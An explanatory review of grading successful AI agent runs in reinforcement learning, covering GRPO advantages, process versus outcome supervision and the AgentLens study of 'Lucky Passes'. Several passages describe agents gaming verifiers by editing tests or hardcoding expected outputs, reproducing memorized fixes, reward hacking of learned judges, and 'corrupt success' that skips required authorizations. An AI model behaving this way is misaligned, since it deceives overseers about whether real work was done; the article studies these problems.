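# Judging how well an AI agent succeeded: language-model grading of successful runs in reinforcement learning

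## What a pass-or-fail reward tells a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For language models that write code or operate other software, the score often comes from an automatic check of the end result, which shows whether the attempt solved the task but not how. Some researchers now use a second language model to grade the quality of successful attempts.

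*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two attempts to fix the same software bug in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues on which an agent's patch has to pass a set of tests. In one, the agent opens a few relevant files, finds the cause, changes a few lines and runs the tests to confirm the fix. In the other, it makes an edit, sees the tests fail, and keeps trying very similar edits until one passes. Both attempts get the label "resolved" and would earn a reward of 1 in training.

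The agent is a language model that acts over several turns. It issues a command, the environment (such as a code repository with a terminal) returns some output, and the model chooses its next action based on everything so far. A trajectory, or run, is the full record of one attempt, including the agent's messages, its actions and the environment's output. The test suite is the verifier, an automatic check of the result. For a mathematics problem, the verifier might compare the final answer with a known one. A binary verifier reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the result and 0 if it does not. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual setting, in which the reward arrives only after the last turn.

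A programmer could easily tell the two runs apart by reading their records. A language-model judge automates that reading. It is a language model that takes in a run, or only its result, and returns a score or a label, often using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, sometimes with weights. For the bug fix, a rubric might include whether the agent found the cause before editing and whether it tested the final patch. The resulting score is a process score, which is separate from whether the run passed.

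### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

What a reward of 1 does to the model depends on the training method. A widely used one is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method it replaced, proximal policy optimization, needs an additional model, typically about as large as the agent itself, to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO drops that model and compares the agent's attempts with one another:

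1. The current model attempts the same task G times. Shao and colleagues used 64 attempts per question; smaller groups, of 8 or 16, are common.
2. The verifier gives each run a reward, R₁ to R_G.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each run's reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ.
5. It then makes runs with a positive result more likely and runs with a negative result less likely.

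Steps 3 and 4 give the run's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token that the model wrote in run *i* gets this same advantage. (The full method also limits how far one update can move the model and penalizes drift from a reference model. Neither changes the argument here.)

Suppose the agent tries the bug four times, and two runs pass. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. Training pushes the model towards the two passes and away from the two failures, as it should. But if one pass was the careful fix and the other the string of near-identical edits, both get +1, and so does every failed edit along the way. Jung and colleagues say that one of the method's faults is that uniform credit can reinforce mistakes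 in successful runs and penalize useful progress in failed ones.

Now suppose all four runs pass. Every reward equals the mean of 1, so the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard implementations set the advantage to zero instead. The group then contributes nothing to what the model learns from reward, and the same is true if all four runs fail.

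| Runs that pass, out of four | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

In the row with a single pass, the task is hard and that run gets the largest advantage of any passing run in the table, whether the agent understood the bug or found the fix by chance.

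Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts had the same result, while not dividing reduces the weight of hard questions with only a few correct answers, from which the agent may have the most to learn. Jung and colleagues only subtract the mean. When two of four attempts pass, the passes get +0.5 and the failures −0.5, instead of +1 and −1. Both passes still get the same score, and if all four attempts pass, each still gets zero.

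Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a more general version of this. If *k* of *G* runs pass, the whole update from that task equals

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\left(\bar{s}_{\text{pass}} - \bar{s}_{\text{fail}}\right)$$

where a run's *s* is the direction in which to change the model's parameters so as to make that run more likely, and the bars denote averages over the passing and the failing runs. The fraction in front is the group's standard deviation. It peaks when the group splits evenly and vanishes when the group is unanimous. The bracket is the part that matters for quality, because passing runs enter it only through their plain average. A lucky run counts for exactly as much as a clean one.

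### How often a group has nothing to teach

If the agent solves a task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, the G runs in a group all pass or all fail with probability *p*^G + (1 − *p*)^G. For a task that the agent solves half the time, eight runs all pass or all fail less than 1% of the time. For a task it solves nine times in ten, eight runs all pass 43% of the time.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that includes the success rate of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, over 64 attempts at each problem. They estimate that the attempts in a group would either all pass or all fail in 59% of groups of four, 44% of groups of eight, and still 17% of groups of 64. The model solved 7.2% of the problems on every attempt and 4.0% on none, and more attempts can't help at those extremes. An agent working on software tasks would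 have different success rates, so these percentages wouldn't apply to it, but the formula would, provided the attempts are independent.

All-pass groups also become more common as training succeeds. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the number of prompts with perfect accuracy kept rising during training, so fewer prompts in each batch had any effect. Dynamic sampling, the paper's remedy, discards every group whose attempts all passed or all failed and draws new prompts until the batch contains only mixed groups. When it was added as the last of several changes, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition went from 42 to 50. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that the method requires extra generation because the model has to produce the discarded attempts too. In Bay and Yearick's simulated training run, it needed 3.5 times the sampling.

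Discarding these groups is sensible when the reward is binary, but it also removes the tasks that the agent solves every time, which offer the most successful runs to compare for quality. To rank those runs, the trainer needs another source of reward, such as a judge's score.

### Process against outcome in mathematics

Grading the work as well as the answer is older than GRPO. Researchers first tested it at length on mathematics problems, calling feedback on each step "process supervision" and feedback on the final answer "outcome supervision".

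*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It measured both the error rate on final answers and "trace error", the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Human raters checked 200 solutions with correct final answers for each model. In one example, a man changes his face mask twice per outing and goes out three times a day, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly gets six masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies six by two, and gets the correct answer of 12.

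Two of their models show this most directly. One started with five worked examples and then trained repeatedly on those of its own solutions that reached the correct final answer. The other learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% and 22.3%, but their trace error rates were 19.8% and 11.4%. The trace error rates are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. Depending on whether one rater or both had to object to a step, the first model's rate ranges from 7.9% to 31.7% and the second's from 4.8% to 18.0%. It is still plausible that the first model made more trace errors, a difference that checking only the final answers could not have revealed.

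The paper's best result, however, came from a system whose reward model (a model that learns to predict whether a solution is good) was trained only on final-answer labels. This system cut trace error to 3.4%, against 14.0% for the best earlier system. Uesato and colleagues found that the predictions of such a model agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. They guess that recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They also warn against generalizing from mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so rewarding correct answers also rewards good steps. In other domains, bad behaviour can raise the score. A coding agent that may rerun the tests without limit looks closer to this second case, because it can pass by retrying blindly.

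*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more labels. People marked individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A reward model trained on these labels picked the most promising of many candidate solutions to each problem in a 500-problem test set, and 78.2% of its picks were correct. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a model trained on final answers. The two models had different training data, but step labels also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data.

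This is good evidence that step labels help in finding correct answers, but much weaker evidence about grading successes. Lightman and colleagues deliberately showed their labellers convincing wrong solutions, and only 14.2% of the labelled solutions ended correctly. They used labels only up to the first wrong step, so they note that both kinds of supervision give the same information about a correct solution. The neutral label covered steps that were valid but made no progress, and the scoring rule that worked best counted those steps as positive, so a solution could include unproductive steps with little penalty as long as it made no errors. They also never used reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions.

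*ScalePRM* (2025) describes the cost of step labels as a main obstacle to wider use, and most of the automatic substitutes it reviews need a known answer. An agent's steps are also harder to label, because opening a file that proves irrelevant, for example, isn't an error in the way that a wrong subtraction is. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut, and methods have to estimate it from how the run ends.

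There was also a case for avoiding learned graders altogether. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model with fixed rules, chiefly whether the final answer is correct. The company DeepSeek did not use learned reward models of either kind for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the model being trained finds ways to earn a high reward that the designers did not intend. An agent can't earn reward from a verifier that ignores quality by describing its work in flattering terms. It might with a language-model judge, so anyone who adds one has to address that risk.

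### Partial credit and decisive steps

Giving partial credit to failed runs is a different problem from judging the quality of successful ones, although the same paper may tackle both. When every attempt at a hard task fails, a binary reward scores them all the same, but the trainer wants to reward the attempts that got furthest. Liu and colleagues do this by splitting a hard mathematics problem into a chain of sub-questions. The model sees the questions, but only the verifier sees the answers. A correct sub-answer earns credit if all the earlier ones are correct too, regardless of style or method. In a separate, later stage of training, a judge grades the quality of only those solutions that have reached the correct answer.

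Locating the step that decided a run's outcome is a separate problem. A run of forty actions may fail because of one early mistake, in which case lowering the probability of all forty is wasteful. The labels in PRM800K addressed this for mathematics by marking the first wrong step. For agents, Jung and colleagues start from successful runs. A judge compares a passing run with failed runs at the same task and proposes a short stretch of actions that may have made the difference. The training program then restores the environment to its state just before and just after that stretch, lets the current model continue several times from each point, and compares the success rates. If the later point does better, the actions in between earn a bonus proportional to the gap. The bonus measures how much those actions raised the chance of passing, so a lucky edit can earn it as well as a reasoned one.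 The method also needs failed runs for comparison, so it can't be used when all the runs pass.

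## What separates a clean success from a lucky one

A clean success is a run that passed the verifier by a sound method, one that should work again. A lucky success passed even though its method gave little reason to expect a pass. The difference depends on how further attempts would go, but a judge normally reads the record of only one attempt. Many passing runs also have a fault that has little to do with luck. For example, an agent may fix a bug correctly after a long search in the wrong directory, or fix it at once and never test the fix.

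### Five ways a pass can fall short

Five more specific faults cover most of these cases, and one run can have several of them.

| Shortfall | What went wrong | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile method | The same approach would rarely pass again | Only in repeated runs, though one record may contain hints |
| Incomplete result | Part of the task remains undone, and the verifier misses it | In the final result, under closer testing or review |
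| Unverified result | The agent stopped without checking its work | In the record of the run |
| Wasteful path | Much of the agent's work contributed nothing | In the record, best read next to other runs at the same task |
| Exploited check | The agent satisfied the verifier without doing the task | Usually in the record or the final result, but a memorized answer may show in neither |

A success that comes from a fragile method is the closest to luck in the everyday sense. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models as customer-service agents on τ-bench, a benchmark in which another language model plays the customer, and ran each task four times. On the retail tasks, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of its runs. It solved 92% of the tasks at least once but only 58% all four times. It therefore had mixed results on about a third of the tasks, which accounted for roughly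 a quarter of its successes.

Reruns measure how often the agent succeeds, not how reliable the method from one run is, because the agent may take a different approach each time and the simulated customer may behave differently. Four runs are also too few to estimate the success rate well, since an agent that solves a task 70% of the time will still pass all four about 24% of the time. A grader can find warning signs in the record of a single run, such as an edit the agent gave no reason for, but can't determine the success rate from it.

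An incomplete result is a fault in what the agent delivered, so the final result is the place to look for it. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that the tests in SWE-bench often check too little to catch it. The record of the run may help a reviewer see what is missing, but the gain can be small. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026), review agents examined 339 pieces of code that other agents had written for 113 tasks. A language model had already compared each piece with a reference solution and listed 882 problems for the reviewers to find. Reviewers who saw only the code change and the repository found 23.0% of them. Those who also had the full record found 25.9%, and the record helped in only four of the six set-ups. More selective ways of presenting the record worked better, and the best reached 30.4%.

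One of their examples shows why the record has some value but can't replace testing. An agent was extending cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects, and wrote that its new conversion route would still respect developers' custom conversion functions. The reviewer tested this claim by registering a custom function that always returns 999, and the new route returned 1 instead. The agent's message gave the reviewer the idea for the test, but only running the code exposed the defect. A judge that only read the record could easily have accepted the claim.

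It is easy to see that an agent did not verify its result, but harder to tell what that means. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applied fixed rules to 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench. One rule flags a run if its last five actions include no recognized test or other validation command after the final edit. It flagged 63.2% of the runs that solved the task and 58.2% of those that failed. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the flag was somewhat more common among failures. Because the rule checks only five actions, it also flags an agent that tests its last edit and then reads six more files. Still, these figures give no reason to treat a missing final check as a sign that the answer is wrong.

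Writing a lot of tests doesn't mean that the answer is right, either. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) measured the stretch of each run between the first and last time the agent wrote a test file. It averaged 43% of the run on unsolved issues and 38% on solved ones. A missing check still means that the agent had little evidence for its fix when it stopped, which matters to a user who has no hidden test suite to check the fix.

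To call a path wasteful, a judge needs to know roughly how much work the task required. Shu and colleagues describe a bug in the testing tool pytest that one agent fixed in 10 steps without a failed action, while another took 49 steps with repeated failures. The comparison is easy because the task was the same. Across different tasks, length is a poor measure because hard tasks produce both longer runs and more failures. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an analysis of 9,374 runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, in which the familiar link between longer runs and failure reversed once they controlled for difficulty. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that the order in which an agent reads, patches and validates distinguishes success from failure more consistently than length does.

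More specific signs of waste have the same problem. Shu and colleagues looked for search loops, defined as at least ten searches or file reads in a row without an edit or test. These loops occurred in 41% of solved runs and 56% of failed ones, but the gap between easy and hard tasks was wider, at 34% and 68%. And a search that finds nothing may still have been sensible to try.

An agent exploits the check when its actions make sense only as a way to satisfy the verifier. It might edit the tests, or write code that returns the expected outputs without computing them. This normally leaves a command or a line of code that a reader can find. Memorization is harder to detect, because a model that remembers the fix goes straight to the right line in the record, as an expert would. SWE-bench tasks come from public repositories, where the fixes are also available, and Shu and colleagues cite earlier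 work in which agents' patches reproduced benchmark material from memory.

These five don't cover every fault. In customer service, an agent can leave the database in the right state after skipping a required authorization or misstating the refund policy. Cao and colleagues call this "corrupt success" and found it in 27% to 78% of the successes that τ-bench reported. Their judge was GPT-5, which was also one of the three agents being assessed.

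Such counts depend heavily on which rules one includes. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 runs with a perfect reward broke at least one procedural rule. One of those rules forbids an agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same message. A customer might never notice a violation of this rule, but 128 of the 140 runs by the same model broke it.

### How AgentLens scores a run

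AgentLens, by Sahoo and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to count weak passes in coding and the source of the two contrasting bug fixes described earlier. It uses fixed rules and no language-model judge. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) gave the same name to an unrelated benchmark, in which language models write reviews of each run.

They collected 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All the models worked through OpenHands, an open platform that lets a model edit files and run commands. For 47 of the tasks there were enough passing runs to build a reference, which left 1,815 runs to score. Of these, 1,136 had passed. The scoring works as follows:

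1. **Label each action.** The rules assign every action to exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration (planning and bookkeeping). The label depends on context as well as on the tool. Reading a file usually counts as exploration, for example, but after an edit it can count as verification. An approach that looked only at the tool put 70–80% of actions into a single stage.
2. **Build a reference for the task.** The program merges five passing runs into one graph. Where the runs did equivalent things, such as reading overlapping lines of the same file, they share a path, and where they parted, the graph branches.
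3. **Compare the run with the graph.** The program measures how closely the run follows its best-matching path and how much of the whole graph it covers. It also compares the mix of stages in the first, middle and last third of the run with the mix in the reference. A run that tests early and explores late scores badly here.
4. **Measure coherence.** This asks whether the run moved forward through the stages or kept falling back, with a penalty for blind retries, meaning repeated near-identical attempts.

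With *F* forward moves, *B* backward moves, *r* blind retries and *T* moves in all, coherence is essentially

$$H = \frac{F}{F+B}\left(1-\frac{r}{T}\right)$$

A run that explores, edits and then tests, without going back, gets a coherence score of 1. Sahoo and colleagues contrast it with a chaotic run that has six forward moves, two backward moves, four moves within a stage, and four blind retries. The chaotic run scores about 6/8 × (1 − 4/12), or 0.5.

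With every part on a scale from 0 to 100, the combined score is

$$f = 0.20 \times \text{path match} + 0.15 \times \text{coverage} + 0.30 \times \text{coherence} + 0.35 \times \text{stage timing}$$

The score gives more weight to orderly work than to similarity to the reference, which protects agents that solve a task in an unusual way. About 53% of the passing runs had little in common with the reference but were coherent and well ordered, and they generally scored in the middle tier.

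The tiers are based on a related quality score, which adds 10 points if the run passed. A pass counts as Lucky if it scores below about 46 out of 100, the cut-off that best separated passes from failures in a pilot set of 278 runs. The process in a Lucky Pass therefore looks more like that of a failed run.

### Rates and rankings

Of the 1,136 passes, 229 (20.2%) were Ideal, 785 (69.1%) Solid and 122 (10.7%) Lucky. The models differed widely:

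| Model | Pass rate | Rank by pass rate | Rank by quality of passes | Lucky share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% | 1 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 2 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 3 | 6 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% | 4 | 7 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% | 5 | 8 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% | 6 | 5 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 7 | 4 | 7.6% |
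| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 8 | 3 | 4.1% |

Every model changes place when ranked by quality instead of pass rate. GPT-4o moves the furthest, from last to third. The quality ranking covers only runs that passed, so a weak model might look good simply because it solves only easy tasks. Sahoo and colleagues checked this on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once, and the order by quality stayed the same. When they included failed runs in the average, GPT-4o dropped to fourth, behind Opus 4.6.

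### What the Lucky Passes have in common

A second set of rules sorts the 122 Lucky Passes into five categories. Comparing these categories with the five shortfalls shows that "Lucky" is a misleading name for much of what AgentLens finds.

| AgentLens category | Runs | Typical signs | Closest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | At most eight steps, no waste, no verification | Unverified result |
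| Brute-force convergence | 42 | Blind retries, cycles or repeated backtracking | Wasteful path, perhaps a fragile method |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | Little of the reference implementation present | Incomplete result |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Very long and unfocused | Wasteful path |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | A different approach from the reference | None |

The last row is the clearest problem. In one of these runs, the agent reproduced a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, fixed it and tested the fix. The run scored low because its solution overlapped little with the reference. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that such scores partly reflect gaps in the reference rather than weak behaviour. Without these 15 runs, 107 Lucky Passes remain, or 9.4% of all passes.

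Excessive exploration doesn't make a success lucky either. All five cases came from GPT-4.1. By step 43 of one run, the agent had made a one-line fix to the web framework Django and seen the tests pass. It then spent 57 more steps rereading the same directories, and the whole run used 2.6 million tokens. Those extra steps were wasteful, but they came after the success, so they can't have made it less deserved.

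Brute-force runs averaged 36 steps, of which about 20 counted as wasted under the rules. This category is the most likely to contain fragile methods, but AgentLens assigns it from the record of each run, without checking how often the same approach works. The presence of waste alone is a poor way to tell Ideal runs from Lucky ones, because blind retries occurred in 45% of Ideal runs and 39% of Lucky runs. They wasted more steps in the Lucky runs, at 11.4 per instance compared with 2.7 in the Ideal runs.

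The 41 incomplete implementations need the most caution. The category implies that the patch leaves part of the task undone and that the tests miss it, but the rules assign it by comparing the run with the reference, without further tests of the patch. These runs covered 16.7% of the reference on average, while the Sphinx run, which counts as valid, covered only 11.3%. Low coverage therefore can't show that a patch is incomplete, and some of the 41 may be sound solutions that used a different approach.

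The rules also assign each run only the first category it matches, in a fixed order. A run with blind retries and a partial fix counts only as brute force, so the table understates how often the faults occur together. AgentLens has no category for runs that exploit a check. An agent that went straight to a memorized fix would probably be classed as "minimal and unverified" if it ran no tests, and might rank as Solid if it ran some.

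### What the score was tested against

People checked one part of AgentLens, the rules that label the stage of each action. Five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 actions and reached a consensus on 192. The rules agreed with that consensus 93.8% of the time. Most of the errors involved agents rereading a file after editing it, which the rules tended to label as exploration and the annotators as verification.

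This supports the stage labels but not the quality judgments that AgentLens bases on them. No person rated how good the runs were, and the sorting into categories used no manual labels. Sahoo and colleagues instead tested whether the combined score, without the 10 points for passing, separates passes from failures. They report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.766, which means that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing run 76.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

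The result shows that orderly work and success tend to go together, but not that low-scoring passes are worse than high-scoring ones, which is the claim that matters for grading successes. A score that predicted the outcome perfectly would put every pass above every failure, so no pass would score like a failure. The weights were chosen to separate passes from failures as well as possible in the pilot runs, so the score is tuned to the same signal it is supposed to go beyond. A simpler method, which compares a run with the single most similar passing run, separated the outcomes better (0.805), though it gives less detail about where a run went wrong. A more direct test would be to have engineers rate passing runs without seeing the scores, or to check whether agents fail more often when they repeat the approach of a Lucky Pass.

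The rate of 10.7% also depends on which runs go into the reference. The rate was 8.3% when Sahoo and colleagues rebuilt the references from the released data and left out runs by the model being assessed. Lucky Passes can also become part of a reference, and 30 of the 47 tasks had at least one among their passing runs. Excluding them from the references raised the rate from 8.3% to 9.2%. The ranking of the models was more stable than the rate.

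Ten tasks account for 63% of the Lucky Passes, so a few unusual tasks could have a large effect. Of the 122 Lucky Passes, 16 came from a single bug in the Python library requests. Five of the passing runs on that bug scored between 22 and 88. In the best of these, GPT-4o found the faulty line, fixed it, added a test, ran the relevant tests and reviewed the change. But according to Sahoo and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote only a script to reproduce the bug in one low-scoring pass, and GPT-4.1 made no edit at all in another. Neither run should have passed tests meant to detect the bug. Either the records are missing an edit, or unrepaired code can pass the tests. If the tests are at fault, these passes are evidence of a broken verifier, and we can learn little about luck from them.

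The figures for verification also differ. Sahoo and colleagues list missing verification as a reason for the low score in 94.3% of Lucky Passes, but their breakdown by category shows that only 57 of the 122 (47%) had no verification step. The higher figure may include runs that verified less than the reference did. Either way, it does not mean that nearly all of these agents tested nothing.

AgentLens is good evidence that passing runs differ greatly and that pass rates don't show those differences. The 10.7% figure is a weak estimate of how often agents succeed by luck. But if the true share is near one in ten, a judge that looks for lucky passes has to be very accurate, or most of the runs it flags will not be lucky.

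### Two difficult cases

The first case is a blind search that ends with thorough testing, and one of the brute-force runs comes close to it. GPT-5.2-Codex had to fix a misleading warning in the plotting library matplotlib and began by looking in the wrong directory. It eventually found the right file, wrote a script to reproduce the bug, made a single edit, and then ran the script and tests of edge cases. Under the rules, 12 of its 18 steps counted as wasted. But the agent spent its long search looking for the file, not for an edit that would happen to pass, and it verified its result. The record contains no sign that the fix is incomplete.

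An agent that guesses at fixes may still have a dependable method if its tests are good. Suppose each guess has a 20% chance of being right and the agent's tests accept only correct fixes. Ten independent guesses will produce a correct fix 89% of the time. The agent's success is therefore fairly predictable, even though chance determines which guess works.

Now suppose the tests are weak, and each guess also has a 10% chance of being wrong but still passing. Ten guesses then end in a pass 97% of the time, but only two thirds of those passes are correct, and further guessing won't improve that share. So a judge should consider both what the agent tested and how long it searched. A long search deserves a deduction for waste, and if the tests were weak, it also casts doubt on the result.

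The opposite case is an agent that knows the answer, changes one line and tests nothing. The "minimal and unverified" runs resemble this. They averaged about three steps, and 17 of them came from Opus 4.6. On one scikit-learn task, all six Lucky Passes were runs of this kind from that model. The dataset has about five runs per model and task, so these were probably all or nearly all of the model's attempts. An approach that passes six times on a task isn't fragile there, even though these runs were classed as Lucky Passes.

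Whether the agent's approach would work on other bugs depends on how it knew the answer. An agent that understood the code should do well on similar bugs, but one that remembered the published fix would fail on a bug it had never seen. Running the same task again wouldn't show which happened, because the agent would pass either way. A trainer would have to alter the task or use a bug fixed after the model's training data ended.

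The record alone can establish only that the agent ran no test. A judge can reasonably lower the score for that, since in real use the agent's own test may be the only evidence that the fix works. The judge would need further evidence, such as a failure on the altered task, to call the success lucky.

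## Whether pass-or-fail training weeds out luck by itself

The usual case for grading successful runs rests on three claims: passing runs differ in quality, a binary reward is the same for good and bad passes, and training on that reward therefore reinforces bad methods along with good ones. AgentLens and similar studies support the first claim, although their counts are uncertain. The second is true within a single group of runs, where GRPO gives every pass the same advantage. But training uses thousands of groups, and a method that passes only by luck also fails often. Those failures lower its average reward, so the third claim can be false even if the first two are true.

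### Why repetition discourages guessing

Suppose an agent tries to fix bugs with a sound method in half its runs and by guessing in the other half. The sound method passes 90% of the time and guessing passes 25% of the time, so the agent passes 57.5% of its runs. For simplicity, suppose also that it is trained with the version of GRPO that only subtracts the group mean, and that this mean is close to 0.575. Every pass then gets an advantage of about +0.425 and every failure gets about −0.575.

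A lucky pass earns the same +0.425 as a sound one, and on that occasion training makes guessing more likely. Over many runs, however, the averages are

$$\text{guess: } 0.25 \times 0.425 + 0.75 \times (-0.575) = -0.325$$

$$\text{sound method: } 0.90 \times 0.425 + 0.10 \times (-0.575) = +0.325$$

Training therefore moves the agent from guessing to the sound method, even though the reward doesn't describe that method. This fits Bay and Yearick's formula, which depends on the averages of the passing and failing runs. In this example, guesses make up 22% of the passes but 88% of the failures.

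The result doesn't require a large group. In a group of eight runs, each run counts towards its own mean, which shrinks both averages by an eighth but doesn't change their signs. The average penalty for a guess also grows as guesses become rarer. Once the agent guesses only one time in ten, its overall pass rate is 83.5%, so a lucky pass gets +0.165 and the average guess gets −0.585.

Some careful habits seem to go with passing. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired edition of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 tasks with three sets of tools. Runs in which the agent tested after its last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task, with the tools, programming language and length of the run held constant. If testing causes some of that difference, a binary reward will teach agents to test. But the difference may arise because an agent that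 is stuck or out of time never gets to a final test. Shu and colleagues found no such advantage on SWE-bench Verified using a simpler rule, which checked only the last five actions.

### Where repetition fails

The calculation favours whichever method passes more often, so it discourages relying on luck only when the better method also passes more often and training includes enough passes to show the difference. The examples below use made-up pass rates.

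| Situation | Better method passes | Worse method passes | Runs that use the worse method | Average advantage of the worse method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing on an ordinary task | 90% | 25% | 50% | −0.325 |
| Incomplete fix, weak tests | 90% | 95% | 50% | +0.025 |
| Guessing on a very hard task | 4% | 1% | 90% | −0.003 |
| Wasteful route to the same fix | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0 |

An incomplete fix can pass more often than a complete one because it changes less code and so has fewer chances to break something. If the tests never exercise the missing part, the incomplete fix has the higher average reward, and more repetition makes the agent increasingly likely to produce it. The effect is slow because the two pass rates differ by 5 points, compared with 65 in the first example, so the push toward the incomplete fix is a thirteenth as strong. (It is about a seventh as strong if the trainer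 divides by the standard deviation, which is small in groups that mostly pass.)

On the very hard task, the average still favours the sound method, but training may never produce enough passes for the average to matter. The agent passes 1.3% of its runs, so 90% of groups of eight contain no pass. If training returns to the task ten times, about one group should contain a pass, and the first pass will come from a guess 69% of the time. That guess gets +0.875, while a sound attempt that fails in the same group gets −0.125. This problem matters most for tricks specific to one task. A general habit, such as retrying blindly, appears in runs on many tasks, and its failures on the easier ones still count against it.

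A pass-or-fail reward neither encourages nor discourages waste. A time limit can discourage it, because a slow run may not finish, but the pressure can be weak. Dan and colleagues gave each run 50 minutes. Gemini 3.8 Flash hit the limit in 78 of its 642 runs, and 65 of those still passed with the patch they had at that point. Without a penalty, wasteful habits can become more or less common by chance. In the HaPRL experiments, described in a later section, search quality fell under outcome-only training.

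### Right answers and sound reasoning in mathematics

The best-developed version of the argument from repetition comes from mathematics, where it was part of a dispute over what reinforcement learning teaches. Trained models do better than their base models when each gets one attempt at a problem, but the base model often catches up when each gets hundreds. Researchers measure this with Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. Some concluded that training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce.

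Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that many of the base model's late successes are lucky. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. In one of their examples, about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model assumes that the rhombus is a square and puts the crossing point of its diagonals in the wrong place, but still gets the correct answer, 480.

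Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. If a model makes *G* attempts, of which *C* have the right answer and *D* also have sound reasoning, then

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}, \qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

One study compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by the DAPO method, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. A smaller language model judged each solution's reasoning three times. On Pass@K, the base model eventually overtook the trained one. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts. The gap was smaller on two easier sets of problems, and training did not improve results on a fifth set that includes a lot of physics.

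Wen and colleagues also prove a general form of the calculation above. Let *p* be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

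With *p* = 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 0.25, the numerators are the +0.325 and −0.325 from the bug-fixing example. The proof assumes that α is greater than β, which Wen and colleagues call the "Logic Prior". They accept that this may not always hold, since a model can have biases or false beliefs that happen to lead to right answers, and training would then reinforce those biases or beliefs. They also note that the theorem covers only the questions used in training and doesn't guarantee better reasoning on new ones.

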